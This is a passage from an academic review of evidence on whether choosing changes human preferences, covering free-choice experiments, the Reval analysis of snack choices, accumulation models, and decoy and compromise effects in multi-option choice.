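*Does Choice Change Preferences* (2021) reports the most direct evidence against an effect. In a large, preregistered online experiment with real incentives, people made choices between risky options that revealed nothing about their preferences. The experiment found no tendency for people to later pick the options they had chosen more often than the ones they had rejected. This does not contradict the meta-analysis outright, since people may have less room to reinterpret risky options with stated payoffs than art prints or snacks. Choices that reveal nothing about preferences may also give people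 little reason to deliberate, so they would not change preferences if deliberation causes the change.

### Comparing earlier and later ratings

If values never change and the ratings before and after a choice are equally noisy, both sets of ratings should predict the choice equally well. Lee and Pezzulo describe an analysis of several earlier data sets in which the later ratings contained more information about the choice, and they conclude that noise alone cannot explain spreading.

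Lee and Daunizeau found the same pattern among 65 people who rated 108 sweet snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. After an adjustment for any imbalance between the two responses, the first ratings predicted 68.5% of choices and the second predicted 78.7%.

This comparison can mislead if the experimenters used the first ratings to pair the snacks, as Lee and Daunizeau did for at least half of their pairs. In the worked example, the crisps and pretzels both start with a rating of 5, so the first ratings cannot predict the choice. If the woman's choices contain as much error as her ratings, the second ratings will still agree with her choice about 65% of the time. The second ratings therefore predict the choice much better than the first, even though her values are fixed.

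In Lee and Daunizeau's control group, 58 people chose only after giving both ratings, and their second ratings still predicted their choices better than their first. The improvement was about 10 percentage points in the main group and, by subtraction, about 7 in the control group. Only the remaining 3.6 points (p = 0.008) can be evidence that choosing changed something.

Chen and Risen's first experiment also bears on whether preferences are stable. Nine of the 40 students who chose after both rankings reversed the order of the two prints in their second ranking. If their preferences were fixed and both rankings equally noisy, their choices should have agreed with each ranking roughly half the time. Instead, eight of the nine chose in line with the second ranking. Chen and Risen infer that the older ranking still helped to predict choices, but these counts do not support that.

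Nine people is a very small sample, and they may have remembered the ranking they had just made. Still, the result is what we would expect if some preferences had changed before anyone chose between the prints. Looking at the order of choices within a session would test this possibility more directly.

### Before or after the commitment

If choosing does change ratings, dissonance theory and construction differ on when the change happens. According to dissonance theory, the woman commits to the toaster and then adjusts her opinion of it. Lee and Daunizeau propose that the change comes first and makes the choice possible, so that people are "choosing what they have come to like". In their account, when two snacks seem about equally good, a person isn't confident how much she likes either, so she makes the effort to think about aspects she had neglected. Her estimates move apart until she is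 confident enough to decide.

To test this, Lee and Daunizeau also asked people how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. They reasoned that dissonance should be strongest after choices made with little confidence, and perhaps between snacks that people were certain they liked equally. Their own account predicts more spreading when people end up confident and less when they were certain of their ratings to begin with, and both predictions held.

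Fixed values with noisy ratings predict the same results. Someone who is certain of her ratings probably makes smaller errors, so two snacks she rates equally probably differ less in value. If she rates two snacks equally but chooses one with great confidence, she probably preferred it all along. The comparison with the control group therefore matters here too. The link between confidence and spreading was stronger in the main group than in the control group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the difference for certainty was not significant (p = 0.096). The average spreading, 5.0 points in the main group against 2.6 in the control group, is better evidence that choosing matters.

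The study did not measure effort. Spreading was slightly smaller after slower choices, though one might expect people who deliberate longer to revise their values more. Lee and Daunizeau reply that people can think more intensely as well as for longer, and that closing thresholds would also produce this pattern, because choices take longest when the values fail to separate. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that response times cannot test the account.

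Researchers can also use brain activity to study when values change. Voigt (2022), in *Where do our preferences come from*, summarises an imaging experiment that she and her colleagues published in 2019. While people were making difficult choices, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex and in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, predicted later changes in their ratings. People also looked longer at the items they went on to choose, and longer looks predicted a rise in an item's value even after controlling for which item they chose. Voigt concludes that people gather information by looking and construct new values before they commit to a choice.

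In the gaze-dependent model of Krajbich and colleagues, looking at an item changes how much its value counts at that moment but not the value itself, so the model would not explain a lasting rise in the item's rating. However, people may also look longer at things they already like, and the first rating may have missed that preference. Gaze would then reveal a preference as a choice does, and controlling for the choice would remove only part of the resulting bias.

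Other experiments suggest that the change happens after the choice. The spreading was smaller when researchers used brain stimulation to disrupt the frontal cortex after people had chosen. Lee and Daunizeau argue that the stimulation could have disturbed a new value that people had formed while choosing. This is possible, and the change is hard to date because researchers can measure it only later.

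Memory seems to matter as well. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* links preference change to people's memory of what they chose, and Voigt reports that in her data the change lasted only for choices people remembered. One explanation is that people who remember choosing an item rate it higher to be consistent. Lee and Daunizeau suggest instead that hard choices are more memorable and more likely to involve rethinking. They also cite a study in which people with amnesia showed normal spreading although they had forgotten their choices. But that study used the conventional free-choice design, and Izuma and Murayama point out that noisy ratings could have produced its result without any change in preference.

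### Choices that alter associations

Luettgau and colleagues' experiments largely avoid Chen and Risen's objection because the experimenters decided in advance which characters people would tend to choose. Participants learned to associate six Japanese characters with three foods: one they liked a lot, one they liked moderately and one they liked only a little. Each food had two characters, so the characters in a pair had the same value. Participants then chose repeatedly between one character for the favorite food and one for the middling food, without ever receiving either food.

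People usually picked the character for their favorite food. When they later chose among all six characters, they preferred that one to its twin, although both stood for the same food. They also picked the character that had been rejected less often than its twin. In a second experiment, people chose between the characters for the middling and least-liked foods, and this time they came to prefer the middling food's character to its twin. In a third, that character was paired with a better option about as often as with a worse one, and preferences showed no sign of change.

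In each experiment the twin started with the same value, so it is a better comparison than the first ratings in the free-choice paradigm. The evidence that losing made a character less attractive is fairly weak, with one-tailed p-values of about 0.03 in the first two experiments, while the preference for past winners was clearer.

Participants may have learned only a habit of picking certain characters. Luettgau and colleagues tested this with characters that had been paired with their food either 80% or 20% of the time. When people chose between two characters they had previously picked over others, they preferred the 80% character to the 20% one, which habit alone would not explain. The same comparison between characters they had rejected was inconclusive.

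The change was probably in the link between a character and a food, since nothing suggests that people came to like the food itself more. This matters for ordinary snacks only if people value them by recalling things about them. In that case, choosing an orange because it is healthy could strengthen the link between oranges and health, making health come to mind more easily next time.

Deliberation can also link the two options. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, Biderman and Shohamy (2021) asked people to choose between paintings for a later auction and give their reasons. People then learned whether each chosen painting made a profit, but learned nothing about the rejected ones. When they later chose between two rejected paintings, only 43% of their choices went to the one whose chosen rival had made a profit. The tendency to avoid that painting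 was stronger in people who better remembered which paintings had appeared together.

The news about the chosen paintings caused this effect, not choosing alone. But people revised the value of a painting they had learned nothing about, which would not have happened if stored values changed only with experience of the item itself.

### Spreading in accumulation models

Ordinary accumulation models take fixed values as inputs, so it is not obvious how they could explain spreading. Lee and Pezzulo tested whether they could, using data from two earlier experiments in which participants rated the overall value of snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. The 457 participants in their analysis had also rated how pleasurable and how nutritious each snack was.

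Three models were fitted to each person's choices and response times and then used to simulate the experiment. The plain drift-diffusion model uses the overall ratings. The multi-attribute version adds together separate streams of evidence for pleasure and nutrition. In the start-time version, one stream can begin later than the other.

None of the models produces a rating after the choice, so Lee and Pezzulo inferred one from the state of the running total at the moment of decision. If the total is E after T seconds, and k is the strength with which a difference in value pushes it, the inferred gap in value is

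inferred gap = E / (kT)

The spreading is the inferred gap minus the rated gap, counted in favor of the chosen snack. With the settings used earlier (k = 0.5 and thresholds at 1), suppose the crisps are worth 20 cents more than the pretzels and the woman picks them after two seconds. The inferred gap is 1/(0.5 × 2) = $1.00, so the spreading is 80 cents. She would have to deliberate for ten seconds for the inferred gap to fall to 20 cents, and such choices take about one second on average. Nearly every choice on this pair will therefore show spreading, even though the underlying values stay 20 cents apart.

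Noise alone produces spreading in the plain model. The accumulated evidence has to reach a threshold before the person decides, and when the options are close, it usually needs some favorable noise to get there. Converting that total back into a value includes the noise. When the options are far apart, drift accounts for most of the total, so the inferred gap is close to the rated one.

| | Spreading, easy choices | Spreading, hard choices | Hard choices that agreed with the ratings |
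|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −0.02 | 0.08 | 76% |
| Plain model | 0.04 | 0.31 | 66% |
| Multi-attribute model | −0.04 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Start-time model | −0.01 | 0.23 | 56% |

All three models show more spreading for hard choices than for easy ones, as the participants did, and all three show less spreading when choices are slow. But for hard choices they produce about three or four times as much spreading as the participants did. The two models with separate attributes also match the ratings on hard choices only slightly more often than chance. Lee and Pezzulo claim only a match in the general pattern, and suggest that their way of calculating the spreading may need adjusting.

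Attribute disparity measures how much two options differ in what makes them good when their overall value is held constant. A chocolate bar and an orange have high disparity, and two similar chocolate bars have low disparity. Participants showed more spreading when disparity was high. Both models with separate attributes reproduced this link, but the plain model could not, because its only inputs are the overall ratings.

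A likely reason is that people weight pleasure and nutrition differently when they choose than when they rate. As in the earlier example of taste days and health days, this shift matters when the options are a chocolate bar and an orange, but not when they are two similar chocolate bars. If the weights shift, the construction view therefore predicts that spreading depends on disparity, which does not follow from noise in a single stored value per snack.

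Lee and Pezzulo conclude that a model of this kind can fully explain spreading without dissonance after the choice. This goes beyond what their simulations show. They do not model how people rate a snack, before or after choosing. The spreading they compare with people's ratings comes from the accumulator, and they have to assume that people's later ratings resemble it.

The simulated values are also constant. Each snack's pleasure and nutrition have fixed scores and weights, and nothing carries over to later occasions. Even in the start-time model, the evidence changes during a decision only because one attribute enters late. These are models of fixed-stock construction, and they produce spreading without any change in what the person thinks of either snack. Yet shifting weights alone cannot explain earlier findings, mentioned by Lee and Pezzulo, that ratings of single attributes also spread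 after a choice. Someone who picks the orange, for example, may go on to rate it as more nutritious.

Everyone in the two experiments chose after the first set of ratings and before the second, and no group chose after both. Noisy ratings could therefore account for some or all of the 0.08.

### Learning a value or changing it

A real effect of choosing on ratings does not by itself refute the readout view. A person may learn about a fixed utility while she deliberates, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. If she remembers what she learned, her later ratings will usually favor what she chose.

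Lee and Pezzulo object that in such models both options start with equal estimates, so the gap between them can only grow during a decision, whereas many real gaps shrink. This is not a strong objection. As they acknowledge, it fails if people begin with different estimates, and noise in the ratings would make some gaps shrink anyway.

How long the change lasts is more informative, since what a person learns about a fixed value should stay useful. Lee and Pezzulo cite evidence that spreading is greatest during deliberation and partly disappears by the next rating, and the Singapore experiment found no effect for faces after two weeks. Sharot and colleagues found that people still favored holiday destinations they had chosen about three years earlier. But the control choices in that study also came three years later, and Izuma and Murayama note that it did not report a significant difference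 between the two conditions then. The evidence leans towards a change that fades, though a change could also fade because people forget what they learned about a fixed value.

A choice can also affect a person's preferences among options that were not part of it. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose that people store preferences as a position in a space of attributes and adjust that position to fit their past choices. They report that making a free choice increased people's preferences along related attributes. So someone who picks an orange because it is healthy should afterwards be more inclined to pick a banana over crisps. A defender of fixed values could say that the choice revealed how much this person already cared about health. If so, we would not expect them to go back to caring mostly about taste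 an hour later.

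## Whether values drift over a series of choices

Most experiments on choice-induced preference change compare ratings from before and after a single choice. Researchers can also ask a person to make a couple of hundred choices in a row and check whether recent choices predict the next one better than older choices do. If the person's values are fixed and their errors are independent, recent choices should not predict better.

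### Errors that outlast a decision

Adding up samples removes only the errors that are independent across samples. Zylberberg and colleagues doubt that the errors in snack choices are independent, because a craving for salt can last across samples and perhaps across several choices.

Suppose a woman wants crisps more than pretzels by $0.50 on average. Her state of mind moves this gap up or down, with a standard deviation of $0.50, and stays the same throughout a decision. Each sample also has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of $2. The average of n samples then has a variance of

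0.5² + 2²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

| Samples | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that it favors the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.06 | 60% |
| 16 | $0.71 | 76% |
| 100 | $0.54 | 82% |
| Unlimited | $0.50 | 84% |

She will take the pretzels about one time in six, however long she deliberates. If deliberation constructs preferences, she wants the pretzels more on those occasions.

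A lasting state of mind also links her choices together. Suppose she faces this pair twice and takes 16 samples each time. If her state of mind is the same on both occasions, her two choices match about 75% of the time. If it has changed completely in between, they match about 64% of the time. She picks the crisps on 76% of occasions either way, so an experimenter can't detect the link from her overall choice frequencies and has to look at which choices came close together.

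### The Reval algorithm

The experiment by Bakkour and colleagues suits this analysis because each snack appeared seven times. Participants made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, seeing 150 different pairs and 60 of those twice. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The choices took place during three scans of about seven minutes each.

Zylberberg and colleagues first checked whether the prices were the best available predictor of people's choices. For each choice, they estimated the value of every snack from the person's choices between other pairs, then predicted the choice from these estimates. The estimates predicted better than the person's own prices for 26 of the 30 people. When they simulated people who did choose according to their prices, the prices predicted better, so the method does not automatically favor its own estimates.

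They then wrote an algorithm called Reval, which starts with a person's prices and works through her choices in order. After each choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount, δ, and lowers the value of the rejected one by δ. Suppose a woman prices crisps at $1.50 and pretzels at $1.40 and chooses the crisps. If δ is $0.18, the crisps rise to $1.68 and the pretzels fall to $1.22, so the gap grows from 10 cents to 46. The new values apply the next time either snack appears.

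The researchers fitted δ separately for each person. It was positive for everyone and averaged $0.18 (standard error $0.016), which is large on a scale that runs only to $3. At that average, a snack that a person chose on its first six appearances would be worth $1.08 more than its stated price by the seventh.

The updated values, which the researchers call dynamic values, predicted choices so much better than the original prices that the prices added nothing detectable to a statistical model containing both. Dynamic values also explained response times better, although Reval estimates them from choices alone. Some pairs with similar prices had very different dynamic values, and people chose between them quickly. A drift-diffusion model fitted every participant's choices and response times better with dynamic values than with prices, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. When the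 researchers simulated choices from the fixed prices and ran Reval on them, the best δ was close to zero.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also rose with the dynamic value of the chosen snack, even after the researchers controlled for its price. The price alone had no significant effect after correction for testing the whole brain, and neither did the difference between the dynamic value and the price, which is the part that Reval adds.

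Editors at the journal eLife initially wrote that the imaging results in the paper by Zylberberg and colleagues needed further elaboration to support the claims. The researchers reprocessed the scans and fitted simpler models, and the reviewers accepted the revision. In its final assessment, the journal described the evidence that values change as convincing.

These results are still compatible with fixed values if the prices were inaccurate reports of them. Reval updates an item's value after each choice, much like a chess rating, except that every win counts equally. Someone who underprices crisps will choose them more often than the price suggests. Reval will then move its estimate towards the true value, and the better estimate will also predict the person's response times and brain activity, even if the true value never changes. The simulations do not rule this out, because they assumed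 that the prices were exactly right. This is Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice paradigm, applied to a series of choices.

### Two tests that depend on the order of choices

Across 1,726 repeated choices between the same two snacks, people were more likely to choose the same snack again when the two presentations were closer together (p < 0.0001). Misreported prices cannot explain this. If values were fixed and errors independent, people would be equally likely to repeat their choice after 5 trials or 150.

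Zylberberg and colleagues also ran Reval backwards, from the last choice to the first, again starting from the stated prices. If values were fixed, each choice would be equally informative about them wherever it fell in the session, so both directions should fit equally well. The forward direction fitted better (p < 0.0001).

The researchers conclude that values changed. Their tests rule out fixed values that people misreported once and then read with independent errors, but not fixed values that people read with errors that persist for a while. This second possibility is difficult to distinguish from changing values.

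### Wandering values without an after-effect of choosing

The correlated-evidence model of Zylberberg and colleagues produces the same pattern as Reval, which looks like a theory in which choosing a snack makes people like it more. In their model, each snack's value drifts around its stated price, and choosing has no effect on it.

Suppose a woman values crisps at $1.50 and pretzels at $1.40. While she deliberates, the value of the crisps drifts by chance up to $1.75 and that of the pretzels down to $1.30, so she takes the crisps. When the crisps next appear, their value starts near $1.75, so she will probably choose them again. Reval would count the increase as an effect of the choice, but it happened before she chose.

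The model samples each snack's value every 40 milliseconds and adds the difference between the samples to a running total until the total reaches a threshold. In the versions that best fit people's data, a snack's value after one second of sampling correlated at about 0.11 with its starting value. A much higher correlation would make adding up samples nearly useless, and a correlation of zero would make the model an ordinary drift-diffusion model.

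The researchers then simulated choices from the fitted model and applied Reval to them. The best-fitting δ was positive for every simulated participant and similar in size to the values for real participants. Reval also fitted the simulated choices better in their original order than in reverse (p = 0.004).

Zylberberg and colleagues explain that the forward advantage arises in this model because each snack's value starts at its stated price and gradually becomes less related to that price. Without this starting point, a value that wandered around a fixed average would look much the same forward or backward, so neither order should have much of an advantage. The order test is therefore good at detecting movement away from the stated prices but could miss much other drift.

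If values move away from the stated prices, the prices should also predict early choices better than late ones. Zylberberg and colleagues found a difference in this direction between the two halves of the session, but it was not significant (p = 0.32). This is only weak evidence against drift. In the fitted model, most of the connection between a snack's value and its stated price disappears within the snack's first appearance or two, so comparing halves could easily miss the change.

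The model also leaves out much of what the researchers mean by a state of mind. Each snack's value drifts separately, so someone who chooses an orange because she is thinking about health becomes no more likely to choose a banana afterwards. Reval has the same limitation because it changes the values of only the two snacks on offer. Shifting construction predicts that the change will spread to other snacks with the same qualities, but neither analysis tests this.

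A defender of readout can accept the model and interpret it differently. An old bathroom scale that reads heavy in the morning may still read heavy an hour later, although the person's weight has not changed. If people read fixed stored values with an error that persists in this way, the evidence would still change from one occasion to the next, and their choices would match the model exactly. But calling the change an error implies that the woman should have ignored it, and it is hard to see why she should ignore a craving for salt when choosing a snack she will eat soon.

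### Other explanations

People may remember their earlier answers. If a woman recalls choosing crisps over pretzels five minutes ago, she may repeat the choice to be consistent or to save effort. She would be less likely to repeat a choice from twenty minutes ago because her memory would have faded, even if her values stayed the same. Memory and inaccurate prices together explain every result except the forward advantage, because a remembered answer links two choices equally in both directions.

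Slow changes in alertness could also make nearby choices more alike. Suppose someone is alert for half the session, when she picks her preferred snack 90% of the time, and distracted for the other half, when she picks at random. Two choices match if both or neither go to the preferred snack. On average, two choices from the same spell will match 66% of the time, and two from unrelated moments 58%, even though her values never change. One reviewer of Zylberberg and colleagues' paper pointed out that drifting motivation or attention can produce similar links between judgments in perceptual tasks. Such links therefore don't prove that people construct values. But random spells of distraction would not explain the forward advantage.

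Another reviewer suggested that people might favor snacks they had often chosen before without valuing them more. In a drift-diffusion model, those snacks would get a head start in the running total of evidence. A head start matters most in quick decisions, because evidence has less time to outweigh it, whereas a change in value affects the evidence throughout. Response times could in principle distinguish the two explanations. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that a varying starting point might explain their results, but they did not fit such a model.

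Hunger is another possible explanation for the drift, because it could change people's values without deliberation. Nobody ate during the session, so fullness cannot explain the drift, but people may have become hungrier. To change choices, growing hunger would have to raise the value of filling snacks more than light ones, since raising the value of every snack equally would have no effect. The reviewers also noted that in everyday life people often want something less once they have had it, so the tendency to choose the same snack again may partly result from choosing without eating.

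Perhaps the most serious rival explanation is that people learn about a fixed utility, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, and carry their estimates over from one choice to the next. Choices close together would then agree more often because they share the same mistaken estimate. The forward order would fit better because people's prices reflect what they believed at the start. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* similarly describes choice-induced changes as "value refinement".

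Learning should also make choices more consistent over the session, but Zylberberg and colleagues report in their reply to the reviewers that choices agreed with dynamic values about equally well in the first and second halves. This favors drift over learning, though they did not design the comparison to test learning, and people may learn most in their first few choices.

### During or after deliberation

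Zylberberg and colleagues say they cannot determine whether values change while people deliberate or after they choose. The correlated-evidence model can explain the data without a change after the choice, but a model in which choosing alters values would also fit. In the correlated-evidence model, a value that drifts returns to its average as the person takes more samples, whereas the steps in Reval are permanent. The researchers did not fit a version of Reval with steps that fade.

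When the researchers let the two snacks' values change by different amounts, the chosen snack's value rose by more than the rejected snack's fell (p = 0.006). They suggest that people look longer at the snack they go on to choose. In their model, sampling a snack more gives its value more time to change. People may also better remember what they looked at for longer.

Evidence about gaze complicates the first of these explanations. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalyses six food-choice studies, and its results suggest that the link between looking and choosing arises largely after people have decided but before they respond. If so, the extra looking comes too late to affect the evidence behind that choice. It could still strengthen people's memory of the chosen snack, which would point to a change after the decision.

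### Evidence from other experiments

Zylberberg and colleagues also applied Reval to two published experiments. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, people priced 16 snacks and chose twice between every possible pair. In Sepulveda and colleagues' experiment, 31 people priced 60 snacks and alternated between blocks of 40 trials in which they picked the snack they liked more and blocks in which they picked the one they liked less. In both experiments, the dynamic values separated slow decisions from quick ones better than the prices did, and δ was larger than in simulations with fixed prices.

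In the order test, the forward direction fitted better in the data from Folke and colleagues (p = 0.002) but not in the data from Sepulveda and colleagues, whether people picked the snack they liked more (p = 0.18) or the one they liked less (p = 0.57). The researchers suggest that switching between the two instructions affected valuation in a way that Reval does not capture. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Misreported fixed values remain a good explanation of the Sepulveda data. The researchers report the test with repeated pairs only for the New York experiment, although the Folke experiment also presented every pair twice.

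No other team appears to have published a replication of the Reval analysis yet, and all the data concern food. Studies of gambles offer the closest parallel. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, model people whose attitude to risk changes gradually. They cite earlier experiments in which people reversed their preferences less often between blocks of trials close together in time than between blocks far apart.

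Their model illustrates how a small drift can affect several choices at once. Consider a 50% chance of $100, a 58% chance of $92 and a 66% chance of $84. One parameter, γ, controls how strongly a person responds to differences in probability. Their formula gives these values in dollars:

| γ | 50% chance of $100 | 58% chance of $92 | 66% chance of $84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.33 | 33.14 | 32.60 |
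| 0.55 | 33.33 | 33.38 | 33.05 |
| 0.60 | 33.33 | 33.63 | 33.50 |
| 0.65 | 33.33 | 33.87 | 33.94 |

As γ rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the person's ranking of the gambles reverses, from riskiest first to safest first. Her preferences between gambles change together because one underlying quantity has changed, as with the weight on health in the snack example.

Birnbaum and Wan recommend presenting each choice twice within a session to separate real changes in preference from errors. They treat a reversal within a brief session as an error and use differences between sessions to detect real changes. This method would count some real changes as errors if values move within a few minutes, as the snack data suggest. The earlier evidence is also disputed. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, argued that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-positive rates and that their results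 do not replicate within the same participant.

Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, found no sign that one choice affects the next. He had 204 people each make 100 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery. Twelve of the pairs appeared twice, fifty trials apart. One appearance came just after a pair designed to make most people take the risk, and the other just after a pair designed to make most people play safe. Taking a risk did not make people significantly more likely to take the next one (the average difference on his measure was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.008).

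This is good evidence against an immediate after-effect of choosing between lotteries, and Wilcox planned the sample to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size he specified. It is weaker evidence against drifting tastes. He designed the preceding pairs to push most people toward one option, so their choices on those pairs reveal little about their appetite for risk at that moment. The lotteries also have stated odds and prizes, so people may rely less on memory and mood than when choosing snacks.

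Supermarket records cover much longer periods. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares shoppers' preferences for meat and vegetables across years, seasons, days and times of day, and concludes that context influences what they buy. These changes could come from shifting tastes, but a shopper may also buy less meat on Tuesday because she bought plenty on Monday.

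## Whether value depends on the other options and on how the question is asked

Preferences that drift over a session are hard to tell apart from errors that last for a while. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing something other than time, for example by adding another option to the menu or asking for a price instead of a choice. On the readout view, neither change should matter, apart from noise.

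### Three effects of adding an option

Suppose a canteen sells three lunches, which a customer scores out of 10 for taste and health.

| | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 8 |
| Pasta | 5 | 5 |
| Burger | 8 | 2 |

Someone who cares equally about taste and health has no reason to prefer one of these to another, since each totals 10. Psychologists have mostly studied three context effects, in which the other options on offer change a person's preference between two options.

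The similarity effect occurs when a new option takes more choices from an option it resembles than from one it doesn't. If the canteen sells burgers and salads and adds a cheeseburger, the new option mainly takes customers from the burger. *Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model* (2017) describes an example, based on one by the economist Gérard Debreu, in which people choose between a Beethoven symphony and a Debussy suite. Adding a second recording of the symphony should make little difference to how many people choose the Debussy.

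The compromise effect occurs when a new option puts an existing one in the middle, and the existing option gains on its rival as a result. If salad and pasta are equally popular at a canteen, adding a burger makes pasta the compromise, and more people then choose pasta than salad.

In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it most resembles. Suppose the canteen sells burgers and salads, then adds a cold burger that scores 7 for taste and 1 for health. It is worse than the fresh burger on both, but tastes better than the salad. Psychologists call the cold burger the decoy, the fresh burger the target and the salad the competitor. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but more people now pick the fresh burger.

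### Which effects a fixed distribution of values allows

The similarity effect is compatible with a random utility model, in which each option's value is a draw from a fixed distribution. Suppose a woman choosing lunch thinks about taste half the time and picks the burger, and thinks about health the other half and picks the salad. If the canteen adds a cheeseburger that she likes as much as the burger, she picks one of the two at random whenever she thinks about taste. Her choices are now 25% burger, 25% cheeseburger and 50% salad.

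Suppose a diner picks a burger and a salad equally often. After a cheeseburger is added to the menu, she picks the burger half as often as the salad. This similarity effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the relative odds of choosing two others. But she still wants the burger and the salad as much as she did before. The effect therefore counts against models in which each option's noise is independent of the others', and not against fixed values.

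The attraction effect, by contrast, cannot arise in a random utility model. In such a model, the woman picks the fresh burger from all three lunches only when its draw is higher than both the salad's and the cold burger's. On each of those occasions she would also have picked it if the salad were the only alternative, so adding the cold burger cannot raise the fresh burger's share, whatever the distributions are. Economists call this property regularity. It also holds for a group of people with different tastes, since each person's chance of picking the fresh burger can only stay the same or fall.

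For some time, regularity was the only one of these principles that no data had violated. According to Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, this changed in 1982, when Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding a decoy could raise the share of choices going to an existing option.

The compromise effect breaks regularity only if it is large enough. If adding the burger raises the pasta's share from 50% to 55%, no random utility model can explain it. If the pasta's share falls to 45% and the salad's to 30%, a random utility model could in principle explain it, but the burger would have to take more customers from the salad, which it resembles less, than from the pasta.

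The attraction effect rules out stored values only if people read them with noise unrelated to the menu. The cold burger might, for example, make people look longer at the fresh one. In the gaze-dependent model of Krajbich and colleagues, this would raise the evidence for the fresh burger without changing its stored value.

### How accumulation models produce the effects

Accumulation models for three or more options keep a running total for each option. Multialternative decision field theory extends Busemeyer and Townsend's theory, in which attention moves between attributes. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) explain the steps of the extended theory in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, using the example of a student choosing lunch.

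At each moment the person compares every option's score on one attribute with the average score of the other options. When the woman thinks about taste, the fresh burger is 3.5 points above the average of the other two, the salad is 5.5 below and the cold burger is 2 above. When she thinks about health, the fresh burger is 2.5 below, the salad 6.5 above and the cold burger 4 below. If she divides her attention equally between taste and health, the fresh burger and the salad each gain an average of 0.5 points per moment, and the cold burger loses 1.

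These comparisons alone would leave the fresh burger and the salad tied. The attraction effect comes from the way totals carry over from one sample to the next. Each option keeps most of its total, say 90%, minus a small share, say 5%, of the totals of similar options. Because the cold burger's total is negative, subtracting 5% of it raises the fresh burger's total. The salad resembles neither burger, so its total doesn't get this increase.

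| Samples | Fresh burger | Salad | Cold burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.3 | −7.4 |
| 30 | 10.1 | 4.8 | −13.4 |

These are average totals, and she will sometimes still choose the salad because her attention moves at random. The similarity effect arises because the totals for the burger and the cheeseburger rise and fall together, so the two split the occasions when her attention has mostly been on taste. The compromise effect arises because the pasta resembles both the salad and the burger and lowers both their totals. The salad and the burger therefore tend to have high totals together, when the pasta's is low, and they split those occasions. The pasta doesn't have to share the occasions when its own total is high.

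Marius Usher and James McClelland objected that the totals are supposed to represent the activity of groups of neurons, which cannot fall below zero, so a negative total could not help a neighbor. In their leaky competing accumulator, totals stay at zero or above, each leaks away steadily, and each pushes down all the others equally, however similar they are. The attraction and compromise effects come from the inputs instead. The person compares options in pairs on the attribute she is attending to, and a disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size.

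Suppose disadvantages count double. The fresh burger is 6 points ahead of the salad on taste, which counts as +6, and 6 behind on health, which counts as −12, so its average input is −3. The table gives the average inputs for four menus.

| Menu | Salad | Pasta | Burger | Cold burger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and burger | −3 | | −3 | |
| Salad, burger and cold burger | −4.5 | | −2 | −6.5 |
| Salad and pasta | −1.5 | −1.5 | | |
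| Salad, pasta and burger | −4.5 | −3 | −4.5 | |

The model adds a constant to keep the inputs positive. Adding the cold burger puts the fresh burger ahead of the salad, because the salad is now much less tasty than two other options. Adding the burger to a choice between salad and pasta puts the pasta ahead, because it is never far behind on any attribute.

Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found context effects when people judged which of several rectangles had the largest area. Treating gains and losses unequally may seem natural when choosing lunch, but it is hard to see why people would do so when judging area. Trueblood and colleagues' model, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, does not rely on loss aversion. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, explain that it also compares options in pairs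 but gives more weight to comparisons between similar scores.

Suppose that a small difference counts at 70% of its size and a large one at 10%. The fresh burger is 1 point ahead of the cold one on both attributes, which adds 1.4 to its sum. The salad is 5 points behind the cold burger on taste and 7 ahead on health, which adds only 0.2 to its sum. The comparison between the fresh burger and the salad adds nothing to either, because the burger is 6 points ahead on taste and 6 behind on health. Each option's total then rises from a random starting point at a constant speed set by its sum, and the first option to reach the threshold is chosen. The speeds vary from one decision to the next.

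*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that a simpler mechanism, a rule based on ranks, can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. Suppose an option earns a point for every option it beats on each attribute, much as in decision by sampling. With the cold burger on the menu, the fresh burger earns 3 points, the salad 2 and the cold burger 1. With salad, pasta and burger, each earns 2, so the compromise gains no advantage. Hasan and colleagues report that the attraction and compromise effects often occur together, and that the similarity effect tends to be weaker where they are strong, so the rule is probably incomplete.

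All of these models take the scores for taste and health as inputs. They explain how the menu could change which lunch someone favors while the burger's taste score stays at 8. Context effects are therefore evidence that people construct an option's overall value as they compare it with others, but they provide little evidence about whether people also construct the scores.

### Whether the effects grow with deliberation

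In the table for decision field theory, the fresh burger and the salad are tied after one sample, and then the burger takes a lead that keeps growing. If deliberation produces context effects in this way, hurrying people should weaken them. In 2012 the psychologist Jonathan Pettibone tested this with four levels of time pressure and found that the attraction and compromise effects were both larger when people had more time.

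This result counts against the idea that the effects are careless mistakes that people would correct if they thought for longer. It is weaker evidence that people build up values over time. Someone in a hurry may not read all the scores, and she cannot respond to a decoy she hasn't noticed. The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator also predicts that the effects grow with time, even though in that model the menu determines the average speeds before the totals start to rise. This happens because, with more time, the random starting points matter less and the differences in speed matter more.

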